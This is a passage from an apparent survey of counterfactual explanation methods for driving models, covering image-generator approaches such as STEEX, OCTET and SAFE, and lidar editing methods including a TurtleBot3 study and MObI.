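Scaling by the median absolute deviation, which made grade averages comparable with exam scores, helps little here. Almost any pixel position can be bright in one frame and dark in the next, so scaling gives most positions similar weight, whether they show a traffic light or a patch of wall.

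Zaher and colleagues agree that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor substitute for human perception. A common alternative compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained network, but if the network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, as ordinary networks are, the distance is too. Zaher and colleagues therefore use activations from networks built to resist such attacks, and report better results than earlier methods on three image datasets. These results make it hard to argue that no distance could work, but a distance that matches human perception still need not match what matters for driving. For example, a change in a parked car's colour is easy to notice but irrelevant to a driver.

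Lidar scans are hard to compare point by point because a list of points has no fixed length and its order need not mean anything. Storing the distances as a grid solves this problem, but a small movement in the scene can then change a value greatly. If a laser beam just misses the corner of a van ten metres away and hits a wall at forty metres, moving the van a few centimetres into the beam's path would change the recorded distance by thirty metres. A search could also move thousands of points by a few millimetres each, which is less than the two-centimetre measurement error of the nuScenes lidar. DiCE, one of the methods designed for tables, gave noisy results when researchers applied it to lidar data.

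### Frames from the archive

Retrieving a recorded frame avoids the invisible noise because the frame is an unaltered camera image of a real street. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, note that the earliest attempts at image counterfactuals compared the query with other real images instead of altering it.

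Such a frame seldom isolates a cause. Suppose the model brakes at a crossing where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The nearest stored frame in which it keeps driving may show no pedestrian, but also no van, a wider, drier road and a green light. Any of these differences could have changed the output, alone or in combination. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *OCTET* that a retrieved image can only be as close to the query as "the dataset granularity allows". Adding more recordings helps, but suitable frames become rarer with each additional detail that must match. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) add in *CounterFlow* that retrieval needs access to the training set for every explanation.

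Freiesleben explains why a frame that is close, but not the closest, can mislead. Suppose two altered versions of a refused loan application would both succeed. They are identical except that the nearer one keeps the applicant's gender and the other changes it. Someone who sees only the second will think that gender contributed to the refusal, although it made no difference. A counterfactual that isn't the nearest shows changes that were sufficient, but some of them may not have been necessary.

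NICE's remedy is to copy values from the stored case into the query, which works for tables because both cases have the same columns, such as income. The pixels in two street images don't correspond in this way. Those that show a pedestrian in one image may show half a shop window in the other, so copying them produces a collage.

Retrieval works best when it can find a frame from the same drive. At the frame rate of the nuScenes cameras, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.2 metres between frames. If the model drove on at one frame and braked at the next, the earlier frame is a very close counterfactual, and it may provide a useful clue by showing the pedestrian still hidden behind the van. But everything else in the view has moved slightly too, and if nothing new has come into sight, the two frames show when the decision changed but not why.

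### Values that depend on one another

Changing one variable while holding all the others constant was already questionable for a loan applicant's income and length of employment. When the variables are pixels, it almost never produces a scene that could exist. Removing a pedestrian means filling 1,800 values with whatever was behind her, which the camera didn't record. The edit also has to remove her shadow, her reflection in the van's window and the lidar points from her coat. If she appears in images from two cameras, both images have to change in the same way.

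Limits on single values, like the caps in the diabetes example, can't enforce any of this. In an image, every value can lie between 0 and 1 while the whole picture is random noise. Freiesleben argues that searches using badly chosen distances tend to break these dependencies and so end up in regions where the model had little training data. Tables have simpler dependencies, and a search that changes only one or two columns often leaves them intact.

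An implausible counterfactual is hard to interpret even when a person can see what has changed. Jeanneret and colleagues note that if the altered image contains an unrealistic patch, nobody can tell whether the model responded to the object in the patch or to the image no longer resembling its training data. An engineer faces this problem if they cover a pedestrian with a grey rectangle and the model drives on.

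Using several frames adds further dependencies across time. Samadi and colleagues consider a driving model that receives the latest four frames at every step, so a counterfactual for it consists of four images, which would be 1,572,864 values in the running example. The vehicles must move between frames as real vehicles could, within the speed limit and along the road. In a simulated highway environment, Samadi and colleagues tested an existing method based on an image generator, and it placed two vehicles off the road.

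Sevellec and colleagues add the missing condition by defining a counterfactual as the nearest input that gets the desired output and has a probability density above a small threshold *ε* among real images of the target class. This excludes noise in principle, but nobody knows the true density of real images, so any method has to approximate it with a trained model. Zaher and colleagues add that a method can satisfy such a condition and still return an adversarial example, because some adversarial examples are realistic. Dependence between values therefore explains much of the failure, but a search that respected all the dependencies could still return a plausible street scene in which nothing relevant to driving had visibly changed.

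### More than one reason to brake

Most methods for explaining image models have been demonstrated on pictures of a single object, such as a face. Zemni and colleagues note that a driving decision usually has to account for all the other road users, the layout and markings of the road, the lights and signs, and how far the driver can see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally modify a single concept, and that a set of them together reveal everything the model relies on. This is reasonable when the model is distinguishing "smiling" from "not smiling".

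At a crossing with both a red light and a pedestrian, there may be no single change that stops the model from braking. If either is enough to make it brake, it will still brake when only the pedestrian is removed or only the light is turned green. Someone who tried only single changes would wrongly conclude that the model ignores both. The nearest counterfactual has to change both together, so it can't show that each was sufficient alone.

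Tables have this problem too, since a lender may refuse an applicant both for her income and for her debts. But a table's columns list the possible reasons, and a program can test them in pairs. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, while the running example has about 77 billion pairs of values, hardly any of which correspond to two things in the street. Multiple causes make it harder to find and interpret a good counterfactual even once the noise is gone, though they do not by themselves make the search return noise.

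### What the search has to range over

A better distance measure would remove the search's bias toward invisible changes, and a plausibility condition would limit it to scenes that could occur, but neither guarantees a change that a person can describe. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes true counterfactuals, which alter concepts that people understand, from adversarial ones, which exploit features of the model that people don't understand. For driving, the search therefore has to run over plausible changes that have names, such as "the pedestrian is absent", "the light is green" or "the van is two metres further back".

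A change that people can name may still be impossible, since moving a van two metres back may put it inside a wall. One way to find changes that are both nameable and possible is to search among the latent codes of an image generator, provided that the codes correspond to things people can name. Another is to return to a short table, in this case of the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. Samadi and colleagues train a small second network to imitate the driving model using this table instead of the image. They run the ordinary gradient search on this network, where changing a position moves a particular vehicle. Because the small network is only an imitation, they then give each candidate scene to the original model as an image to check that its decision changes too.

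## Can image generators produce counterfactual driving scenes that explain a decision?

An image generator is a network trained to turn a latent code, a compact list of numbers, into a realistic picture. If it was trained on street photographs, almost any code produces a street scene. A counterfactual search that adjusts the code instead of the pixels should therefore return a different street rather than the same street with faint noise added.

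### Searching codes instead of pixels

In *STEEX* (2022), Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues derive the new search from the pixel search in two steps. The first step replaces the candidate image *x*′ with *G*(*z*), the image that the generator *G* produces from the code *z*. The second step measures the distance between codes instead of images. The optimiser then minimises

loss(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*′) + *λ* × *d*(*z*₀, *z*)

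Here *z*₀ is the code that reproduces the query, and the loss is small when the model *f* gives the target output *y*′. The weight *λ* now multiplies the distance, so a larger *λ* keeps the result closer to the query. The optimiser calculates how each number in the code affects the image and how the image affects the model's output. It then adjusts the code while the generator and the driving model stay fixed.

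The first step limits the search to images that the generator can draw. The second corrects a flaw in pixel distance, which treats a one-pixel camera movement as a larger change than the disappearance of a pedestrian. If one number in the code controls a car's position, moving the car is a small change to the code, however many pixels it alters. This works only if the code is organised usefully, and the methods for driving scenes differ mainly in how they organise it.

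### STEEX: changing how things look

STEEX uses a segmentation network to divide the photograph into regions belonging to 20 classes, such as road, car and tree. The code has a separate part for the appearance of each class, and the generator redraws the scene from these parts inside the original outlines. The distance between two codes is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding parts.

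Jacob and colleagues applied this to a classifier that predicts from a single image whether the car can move forward. For one scene with a red light and a stopped car ahead, the counterfactual turned the light green and switched off the other car's brake lights. To test whether both changes were necessary, they reran the search and let it alter only the traffic lights. A green light alone was enough to change the output to "move forward", although the stopped car still blocked the way. The first counterfactual alone would not have revealed this to an engineer, because it made both changes at once.

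When the search was restricted to buildings, adding green gleams to a façade could make the classifier output "move forward", and adding red gleams could make it output "stop". The classifier may have learned to treat any patch of red or green light as a traffic light.

Jacob and colleagues tested whether the counterfactuals depend on the model. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a face looks young, one seeing only the top of the picture, one the middle and one the bottom. The counterfactuals for the top classifier changed hats and hair more than those for the other two did. Those for the middle classifier changed noses, glasses and eyes more, and those for the bottom classifier changed necks, necklaces and clothes more. This is good evidence that the search finds what a model uses, because the researchers knew beforehand which part of the picture each classifier could see. However,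 the pictures were portraits, which are much simpler than street scenes.

STEEX's main limitation is that it keeps the outlines of objects fixed, so it can repaint a car but can't move it closer or remove a pedestrian. All the cars in a scene also share one part of the code, so STEEX tends to restyle every car when only one matters, as Zemni and colleagues found. The method also needs training images in which people have outlined the objects, and Jacob and colleagues used 10,000.

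### OCTET: moving, adding and removing things

Zemni and colleagues removed these limits with a generator that describes a scene as 40 elliptical "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its position and shape (two for its centre and one each for size, aspect ratio and rotation) and a longer list for its appearance. The positions and shapes in a whole scene therefore take 200 numbers, about as many as the 189 that describe the object boxes in an average nuScenes moment.

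The generator trained for 17 days on BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving images. Nobody assigned meanings to the blobs, but by the end of training particular blobs corresponded to particular things. The generator omits any blob whose size is zero or less, so the search can make a car appear or vanish as well as move it.

To explain a decision about a photograph, OCTET first has to find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. An encoder network guesses the code in one pass, which captures the rough layout and colours. An optimiser then refines the guess by minimising four things together:

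- the difference between the photograph and the reconstruction in pixels;
- the difference in the activations of a separate network that approximates human perception;
- the difference in the driving classifier's own internal activations;
- the distance between the refined code and the encoder's guess.

The driving classifier gives the same output for the reconstruction as for the photograph in 71.5% of images after the encoder's guess, and in 91.3% after the refinement. Without the classifier's activations, agreement after the refinement falls to 73.0%, although general measures of image quality are about the same. A reconstruction can therefore look right and still lack the features the classifier relied on.

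The second optimisation searches for the counterfactual. OCTET measures the distance between codes as

*d*(*z*₀, *z*) = Σ ( ‖*φ*ₖ − *φ*ₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖*ψ*ₖ − *ψ*ₖ⁰‖₁ )

where the sum runs over the 40 blobs, *φ*ₖ holds the five spatial numbers of blob *k*, *ψ*ₖ holds its appearance, and the superscript 0 marks the values for the query. This is the L1 distance again, which Zemni and colleagues chose to keep the number of changed blobs small. Unlike Wachter and colleagues, they don't scale the entries by how much each one usually varies. The relative cost of moving a car and repainting it therefore depends partly on the units that the generator happened to learn, much as grade averages and exam scores did in the unscaled law-school example.

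For one image, the classifier predicted that the car could go left. OCTET changed this prediction by moving the parked cars on the left closer. As with STEEX, a user can also restrict the search, here to chosen blobs. OCTET changed the prediction by moving a yellow car to the left when it could edit only that car, and by adding a double line when it could edit only the road.

Restricting the search requires knowing what each blob represents. Zemni and colleagues removed each blob from 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each class disappeared. They also plotted where each blob usually appears. Blob 30, for example, is probably a car in the middle of the image, and blob 35 is probably a car on the right.

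Targeted edits can also test a suspicion. In one scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not output "stop". When the search could change only that car, it changed the output to "stop" by moving the car closer and making its brake lights stand out more. When the search could use only car blobs that were absent from the scene, it got the same output by adding another vehicle with its brake lights on. Zemni and colleagues had not expected this and thought it might warrant further investigation.

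The method can also explain networks whose outputs aren't yes/no decisions. Zemni and colleagues applied it to one that marks which parts of the road are drivable. They edited its output by hand to show the result they wanted, then searched for a scene that would produce it. In the resulting images, the network marked a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line. A planned path could in principle serve as the target too, if someone specifies the desired path.

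The OCTET paper tested its driving-scene counterfactuals for realism, closeness and success. It measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, and OCTET scored better than STEEX. It measured closeness with LPIPS, which compares network activations instead of pixels. When OCTET could change only appearance, as STEEX does, it stayed closer to the query than STEEX did. OCTET's success rate, the share of counterfactuals that got the desired output, ranged from about 80% to 100% depending on *λ* and the action.

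### Whether the explanations help people

None of these measures shows that anyone understands the classifier better, so Zemni and colleagues ran a user study. They deliberately built a flaw into a classifier that judged whether the car could turn right. Cars on either side of the road could affect its output, when only obstacles on the right should have mattered.

Zemni and colleagues randomly assigned the 40 participants, volunteers familiar with deep learning, to two groups of 20. Everyone studied 16 images along with the classifier's output for each. One group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for every image, while the control group saw no explanation. Both groups then predicted the classifier's output for 12 new images, without counterfactuals, and described in their own words how the classifier seemed to behave.

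| | With counterfactuals | Without any explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Correct predictions on new images | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned the planted flaw | 65% | 0% |

The difference in predictions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0028) and amounted to about two more correct answers out of 12. The control group scored close to chance because the researchers chose images so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them. A participant who only judged whether the car could really turn right would have scored 50%. The test therefore measured knowledge of this classifier rather than knowledge of driving.

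Zemni and colleagues counted the flaw as found if a participant's answers contained the word "left". Thirteen people in the first group met this criterion. One of them asked whether the training procedure had flipped images horizontally without changing their labels, a plausible cause of such a flaw. But the criterion is crude. Another of the 13 listed cars on the left among the things that influenced the output but, when asked about problems, mentioned only that the classifier ignored the space on the right. Seven people who saw the counterfactuals never mentioned the left side. Zemni and colleagues take this as a warning against automated tests based on the assumption that people will notice a flaw whenever the counterfactual images show it.

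Because the control group saw no explanation, the study can't show that counterfactuals are better than saliency maps. The researchers adapted their procedure from a study of saliency maps, so a third group with such maps would have been a natural addition. The counterfactual group also saw more examples of the classifier's behaviour, 32 rather than 16, because each counterfactual is itself an image with a known output. A control group with 32 ordinary images would have shown how much of the benefit came from the contrast within each pair. Extra examples are unlikely to explain the whole benefit, since nobody in the control group noticed the left side, but they could explain part of it.

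The flaw was also well suited to OCTET because several of its blobs draw cars, so it could easily show that a car on the left mattered. The result is little evidence that OCTET can reveal flaws involving things its generator draws badly.

### SAFE: confining the edit with a saliency map

With STEEX and OCTET, a user who wants a focused explanation has to choose which objects may change. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that this choice can bias the result, because a smaller change elsewhere might have been enough to change the decision. The objection applies mainly to targeted searches, since both methods can also search all parts of their codes at once. SAFE uses a saliency map of the classifier, rather than the user's choice, to decide where to make changes.

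SAFE doesn't search for a code each time it explains an image. Its generator receives the photograph, the saliency map and the desired output, and produces the altered image directly. During training, one term of the loss penalises changes in places that the map marks as unimportant:

‖(*x* − *x*′) ⊙ (1 − *s*)‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and *s* is the map's score for each pixel. This term leaves changes to a pixel unpenalized when *s* is 1 and penalizes them fully when *s* is 0. Other terms reward realistic images and the desired output, and require that the generator can turn the altered image back into the original.

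On BDD100k images, SAFE changed the classifier's output in 93.8% of cases, compared with 55.1% for a similar generator without saliency maps. Samadi and colleagues also report far better realism scores than those of STEEX and OCTET, but they copied the earlier scores from the original papers. Those papers used images twice as wide and twice as high, so the scores are not directly comparable.

| | STEEX | OCTET | SAFE |
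|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | appearance of 20 classes of object | position, shape and appearance of 40 blobs | mainly pixels that the saliency map marks as important |
| Image size | 512 × 256 | 512 × 256 | 256 × 128 |
| Work per explanation | 100 optimisation steps | two optimisations, about 28 seconds | one pass through the generator |
| Counterfactuals that change the output | over 99.5% | about 80% to 100% | 91.4% or 93.8%, depending on a setting |

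SAFE's counterfactuals aren't always easy to interpret. In one street scene, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The classifier's output changed from "stop" to "go", but it is unclear from the image whether all three edits were necessary. SAFE also depends on an accurate saliency map. If the map misses a shadow that caused the "stop" output, the training penalty discourages the generator from changing the shadow, and it has to change something else.

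The generator is also linked to the classifier only indirectly. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the classifier's labels, and the generator learns to satisfy the discriminator. The generator may therefore learn what "go" scenes usually look like, such as empty roads with green lights, rather than the smallest change that this classifier responds to.

### What the generator leaves out or adds

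Counterfactual scenes can only reveal causes that the image generator can reproduce. Zemni and colleagues note that STEEX's reconstructions sometimes miss lane lines and brake lights, two of the details that matter most for the decisions being explained. OCTET preserves these details better, but without one term of its inversion it lost some objects, especially grey cars that blended into the road. If an object disappears during inversion, the search can't show that removing it would have changed the decision.

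Rare combinations cause a similar problem, as a recent method for faces illustrates. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to gradually turn noise into an image. To make a counterfactual, it adds noise to the original photograph, then removes it while steering towards a changed list of named attributes, such as "smiling". A mask computed from a classifier's gradients keeps the rest of the picture close to the original.

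The researchers asked this generator to add beards to women, a combination that hardly occurs in its training photographs. A classifier recognised a beard in 1.3% of the resulting images, compared with 74.8% for an earlier diffusion method. The researchers describe this as respecting the statistics of the data, which is a reasonable aim for image editing but can be a serious fault in explanation. Suppose a driving model brakes for a mattress on a motorway. A generator trained on hardly any images of mattresses on roads may fail to draw one, or may replace it with a car. Unusual scenes are also the ones engineers are most likely to investigate.

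The generator can also add changes unrelated to the decision. Zemni and colleagues acknowledge that when OCTET's counterfactuals differ from the photograph in many places, the main cause is inversion, the step that reconstructs the photograph with the generator. By the LPIPS measure, the reconstruction is already about as far from the photograph as many of the counterfactuals are. STEEX has the same problem, so regions outside the one chosen for editing can differ slightly from the original.

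A simple precaution is to show the reconstruction next to the counterfactual, because both come from the same generator and differ only in what the search changed. It doesn't help with the 8.7% of images for which OCTET's reconstruction alone changes the classifier's output. A tool could check for these cases and give no explanation for them.

### When almost every search succeeds

STEEX changed the output in more than 99.5% of cases for each of the five classifiers that Jacob and colleagues tested. It therefore reliably gives the user an altered image, whether or not that image is informative.

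Like Zaher and colleagues, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example. A classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change that alters the output tends to find these irregularities. To detect such cases, Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights. If a counterfactual changes the classifier's output but not the second network's, it probably exploits an irregularity specific to the classifier's weights.

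In one test, researchers added a small copyright-style tag to photographs of faces so that it coincided with smiling, and the classifier learned to use the tag. DiME, an existing diffusion method, changed the classifier's output in 88.5% of attempts. Only 12.4% of those successes also changed the copy's output, or about 11% of all attempts. On ordinary faces without the tag, 91.0% of DiME's successes also changed the copy's output. DiME's success rate on the classifier was high in both tests, so that rate alone did not reveal the difference.

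Bender and colleagues propose a method that searches for counterfactuals on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, then checks the result on the original. It also forces each further counterfactual to use a different change, which would help when any one of several changes to a scene would be enough to change the decision. On the tagged faces, the method changed the output in 94.0% of attempts, and all of these changes carried over to the copy.

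In another test, a simulated user who knew the truth used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier. The new method's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors, compared with 3.0% for DiME's. This result is more convincing than the carry-over test, which favours a method that already searches on an imitation, because its counterfactuals are likely to suit other imitations too. Smoothing could also hide an irregularity that made a car brake.

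STEEX, OCTET and SAFE did not include a test of this kind, but an engineer could run one by training a copy of the driving classifier and checking whether the gleams on the façades also change the copy's output. If they did, it would be more likely that the classifier had learned to confuse reflections with traffic lights in general.

Counterfactuals can be informative even when the success rate is high. A loan model also has a counterfactual for almost every refusal, and the useful information is what has to change and by how much. OCTET's success rate fell towards 80% when a larger *λ* penalised distance more heavily, so some scenes evidently need larger changes than others. If the distance were shown with the image, users could see whether the decision was close.

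### From portraits and small pictures to driving

Much recent progress in generating counterfactuals has come from diffusion models and flow matching. A flow-matching model learns which direction to move at every point between two sets of images, then follows those directions in small steps from one set to the other. Sevellec and colleagues, two of whom work at the carmaker Stellantis, use flow matching to change an image directly from one class to another. During training, they pair each image with a similar one from the target class so the model learns short routes.

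Their method changed the classifier's output to the desired class in 100% of cases on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and needed far less computation than the diffusion method they compared it with. They observe that the output usually changes early on the route from the original image to the new one, and that the remaining steps make the new image more realistic. The final image may therefore differ from the original in many ways that weren't needed to change the classifier's output.

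The papers on these three methods include no results on driving scenes. Sevellec and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits, Bender and colleagues used faces, artificial squares and tissue samples, and the concept-based method was tested on faces. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels and hold 3,072 values, while the running example image has 128 times as many. Classes such as "frog" and "ship" also describe what a picture mainly shows, whereas "stop" and "go" may depend on a few pixels of a traffic light.

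STEEX, OCTET and SAFE use real driving images, but the models they explain are simple. Two of these models, DenseNet121 for OCTET and ResNet50 for SAFE, are standard image-classification networks that are small by current standards. They make yes/no predictions about a single frame, such as whether the car can turn left, and don't output a speed or a path. In OCTET's experiments, "move forward" and "stop" can both be true of the same scene, because the labels describe which actions are possible, not which one a driver should take.

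Using a single frame also affects what the explanations can show. The classifier can't detect whether the car in front is slowing down, so it has to rely on clues such as brake lights and distance. A model that receives several frames could measure the car's movement and might depend much less on brake lights. A generator that produces one image at a time also has no way to keep an altered car consistent across frames and cameras.

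## Can a counterfactual be built for lidar?

STEEX, OCTET and SAFE alter only camera images, so a car that also uses lidar would receive an altered image and the original scan. A lidar scan is in one respect easier to edit than a photograph, because each beam measures the distance to the first surface it meets. Once someone chooses where to place an added object, geometry determines most of the numbers that have to change.

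### What a lidar edit has to respect

An object usually covers many neighbouring beams. Suppose a lidar takes one reading every two degrees, and a flat box 40 centimetres wide stands one metre away, facing it. The box covers about 11 readings in a row, and all 11 have to drop to between 1.00 and 1.02 metres. If only one dropped, the scan would show a thin post. At three metres, the same box covers only about four readings. A car's lidar also has beams at different vertical angles, so tripling the distance cuts the number of points on an object to about a ninth.

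Researchers who add objects to lidar scans to train detectors have faced this problem. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) points out that placing copied objects at random breaks the link between an object's distance and its point density, so its method keeps each object at its original distance and rotates it around the sensor. *DR.CPO* (2023) thins out an object's points to suit its new distance and removes those on the side hidden from the sensor.

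An object added to a lidar scan also has to hide what is behind it, and may itself be hidden by something in front. In *What You See is What You Get* (2019), a trailer inserted without accounting for this is visible behind a wall that should hide it. The paper corrects this by deleting either the trailer's points ("culling") or the part of the wall in the way ("drilling").

*LiDAR-EDIT* (Ho, Thach and Zhu, 2024) builds these rules into how it stores a scan. It divides the space around the sensor into cells by distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle, so all cells along one beam share the same two angles. After inserting a car, it keeps the nearest occupied cell in each direction and empties every cell beyond it.

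Removing an object is harder, because the scan contains no measurements of what the object was hiding. Ho and colleagues trained a network to fill in the missing background by covering up parts of scans that contain no objects and having the network restore them. They then removed the labelled objects from nuScenes scans and ran a detector on the results. The detector still reported an average of 2.6 objects per scan, which they attributed to false detections. In a counterfactual, a false detection could make the car brake for something nobody meant to add.

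The inserted cars were also a little easier to detect than real ones. The detector's average precision for cars, a score that reaches 1 when it finds every car and reports no false ones, was 0.785 on the edited scans and 0.672 on real scans. Ho and colleagues suspect this is because they don't model beams that hit a surface but return no signal. A driving model might therefore react more strongly to an inserted car than to a real one.

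### A robot that steers by 180 distances

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) use such geometry to explain the decisions of a neural network that controls a TurtleBot3, a small research robot whose lidar scans a single horizontal plane. The network receives 180 distances, one for every two degrees, and three numbers that describe the direction and distance of a goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, each between −1 and 1. Remman and Lekkas know of no earlier counterfactual method for lidar data with this many readings.

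The network learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in randomly generated simulated environments. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for crashing, with smaller penalties for being far from the goal or very close to an obstacle.

A speed can take any value, so asking for one exact alternative would make little sense. The user instead gives a range for each output, from a lower limit *B*₀ to an upper limit *B*₁. The penalty for an output *y* is

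0 if *B*₀ ≤ *y* ≤ *B*₁, and otherwise the smaller of |*y* − *B*₀| and |*y* − *B*₁|

If "reverse" means a forward speed between −1 and 0, then a speed of 0.96 has a penalty of 0.96, while speeds of −0.01 and −1 have no penalty. A counterfactual for "reverse" may therefore show a scene in which the robot barely moves.

Remman and Lekkas first tried DiCE, a method for tabular data that returns a varied set of counterfactuals. In the test scene, the robot had walls on its left and right and the goal straight ahead, and it drove forward at 0.96 while turning slightly left. They asked what would make it reverse almost straight, and expected a large obstacle between the robot and the goal. DiCE, which alters each reading separately, returned a noisy scan that resembled no real surroundings. Raising the weights that should keep the result close to the original didn't help.

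### Searching over shapes

Their own method places circles and rectangles around the robot instead of altering the readings directly. It then calculates what the lidar would measure by raycasting, which means following each beam until it meets the edge of a shape. Each obstacle takes six numbers: one for its type, three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. Five obstacles therefore need 30 numbers, while DiCE has to adjust 180 readings.

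A genetic algorithm searches for suitable obstacles. It starts with random arrangements, scores each one, then combines and randomly alters the best ones to produce the next set. The score combines the penalty for missing the requested range with the total difference between the new scan and the original. The algorithm rejects outright any arrangement that puts an obstacle too close to the robot. Remman and Lekkas chose this method over a gradient search because raycasting and neural networks are generally non-linear and non-convex. In a non-convex problem, a search by small steps can stop short of the best solution.

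The method has two rules for merging the virtual obstacles with the real scan. *min_distance* keeps the shorter of the real and virtual distances for each beam. *gen_priority* uses the virtual distance wherever a beam meets a virtual obstacle within the sensor's range. The table shows the result of each rule for a beam that meets a real wall two metres away.

| Virtual obstacle on this beam | *min_distance* | *gen_priority* |
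|---|---|---|
| at 1.2 metres | 1.2 metres | 1.2 metres |
| at 3 metres | 2 metres | 3 metres |
| none | 2 metres | 2 metres |

The first rule, which resembles culling, describes what would happen if somebody put the obstacles in the room and changed nothing else, so people can recreate the result. The second rule resembles drilling. Neither rule can simply remove a real object. With *gen_priority*, the search can at most replace the object with one farther away.

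In the scene with two walls, this method produced a realistic arrangement of obstacles. Remman and Lekkas concede that the comparison may favour their method, since they designed it for lidar and DiCE is a general tool. The comparison also uses only one scene and judges realism by how the scans look, without a numerical measure. But the version of DiCE they used also has a genetic algorithm, so the improvement probably comes from searching over shapes rather than from a better optimiser.

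### Three cases, two with cardboard boxes

In the first case, the real robot stood in a large room with no obstacles and the goal straight ahead. Remman and Lekkas asked what would make it reverse without turning much. Generating ten counterfactuals took about three and a half minutes, and the four they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. They then put a cardboard box at the obstacle's position in one of the counterfactuals and let the robot drive. It began by reversing, as predicted, but its turning speed fluctuated, probably because the real room differed from the simulated training scenes.

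In the second case, Remman and Lekkas tried to trick the robot into a crash. A large box stood in front of it, and the network responded by reversing to the left. They asked what would make it drive forward instead. One counterfactual added more obstacles in front, which seems illogical. When they placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one, the robot moved forward at first, but then edged back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes without hitting them. They conclude that a counterfactual for one step of a continuing task may not predict what happens next.

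The natural answer to the question was to remove the large box, but the search couldn't find that answer because it used *min_distance*, which can only shorten readings and so can't remove an object. An engineer asking why a car stopped for debris that wasn't there would also need a method that can remove objects.

The third case used a virtual scene with a box two and a half metres ahead, where the robot drove forward and turned left. To find out why it seemed to prefer left turns, Remman and Lekkas searched for what would make it turn right, allowing one added obstacle. In all 100 counterfactuals, the obstacle was on the left. They interpret this to mean that the robot turns left by default unless something is in the way. This is plausible, but the search shows only that an obstacle on the left is enough to change the turn, not how the network acquired the default.

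None of the three cases shows that the method finds the nearest counterfactual. In both cases with cardboard boxes, the weight on closeness to the original scan was zero, so the search accepted any arrangement of its five obstacles that produced the requested speeds. The third case used a small weight, but the printed formula would reward differences from the original scan instead of penalising them. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite. But the obstacles were on the left even with a weight of zero.

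Remman and Lekkas used cardboard boxes to build two of their counterfactuals in a real room, and both times the robot's first movement matched the prediction. STEEX, OCTET and SAFE lack this kind of physical evidence, because they check a counterfactual by giving the generated image back to the classifier. Remman and Lekkas reported only one run for each counterfactual, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often it does.

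### From the robot to the road

A car's lidar records far more distances than the robot's 180. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) stores a nuScenes sweep as a grid of 32 rows and 1,096 columns, or 35,072 directions, about 195 times as many.

The search adjusts obstacles rather than individual lidar readings, and a three-dimensional box takes only seven numbers to describe, so the size of the scan may not be the main difficulty. Computing time is a greater concern. The genetic algorithm scores 100 arrangements in each of up to 100 generations, so one explanation can require 10,000 runs of the model. That is manageable for the robot's small network but slow for a large end-to-end driving model.

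Simple shapes are also less realistic substitutes for objects on a road. In the robot's two-dimensional lidar scan, a rectangle looks the same as a cardboard box. A three-dimensional lidar would record a pedestrian's head, arms and legs, so a cylinder in her place might not match any known category. If the car drove on, an engineer couldn't tell whether the model had failed to respond to a pedestrian or had failed to recognise the cylinder as one.

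Traffic also moves. The robot's network has no memory and decides from a single scan. For a driving model that combines several sweeps, a counterfactual must place the added pedestrian in a slightly different position in each sweep, hiding a different part of the street. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022), an earlier paper that Lekkas co-wrote, stressed that a robot's counterfactual state should be physically possible. For a moving object, this applies to its speed as well as its position.

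### One object in two sensors

Most road vehicles with lidar also have cameras, so an added object has to match in the image and the scan. *MultiEditor* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that editing the two with separate tools often gives the object a different shape or position in each. To address this, it uses a single 3D model of the object, from which a program can calculate its colours and distances from any angle. The method is used to add rare vehicles, such as excavators, to training data for detectors.

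In MObI, the user places a 3D box and supplies one photograph of the object to insert. The program projects the box into the camera image and the lidar grid, and a single diffusion model fills in both areas while exchanging information between them. If the user supplies an empty image instead, MObI deletes an object and fills in the background.

To test the geometry, Buburuzan and colleagues replaced 372 real cars and pedestrians with generated versions in the same positions, then ran a detector that uses both sensors. Its average error in locating the cars rose from 15 to 30 centimetres. Its heading error rose from about 1 to 9 degrees for cars and from about 26 to 43 degrees for pedestrians. Such errors may be acceptable for detection, but a planner might react differently to a pedestrian facing the road than to one facing away.

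MObI also handles unusual objects poorly. Given a picture of a horse, it inserted a brown car. Its training excluded objects less than 100 pixels wide or high, so it was not trained on objects as small as the distant pedestrian in the running example, who would be about 47 pixels wide in a full nuScenes frame.

### Lidar generators and driving decisions

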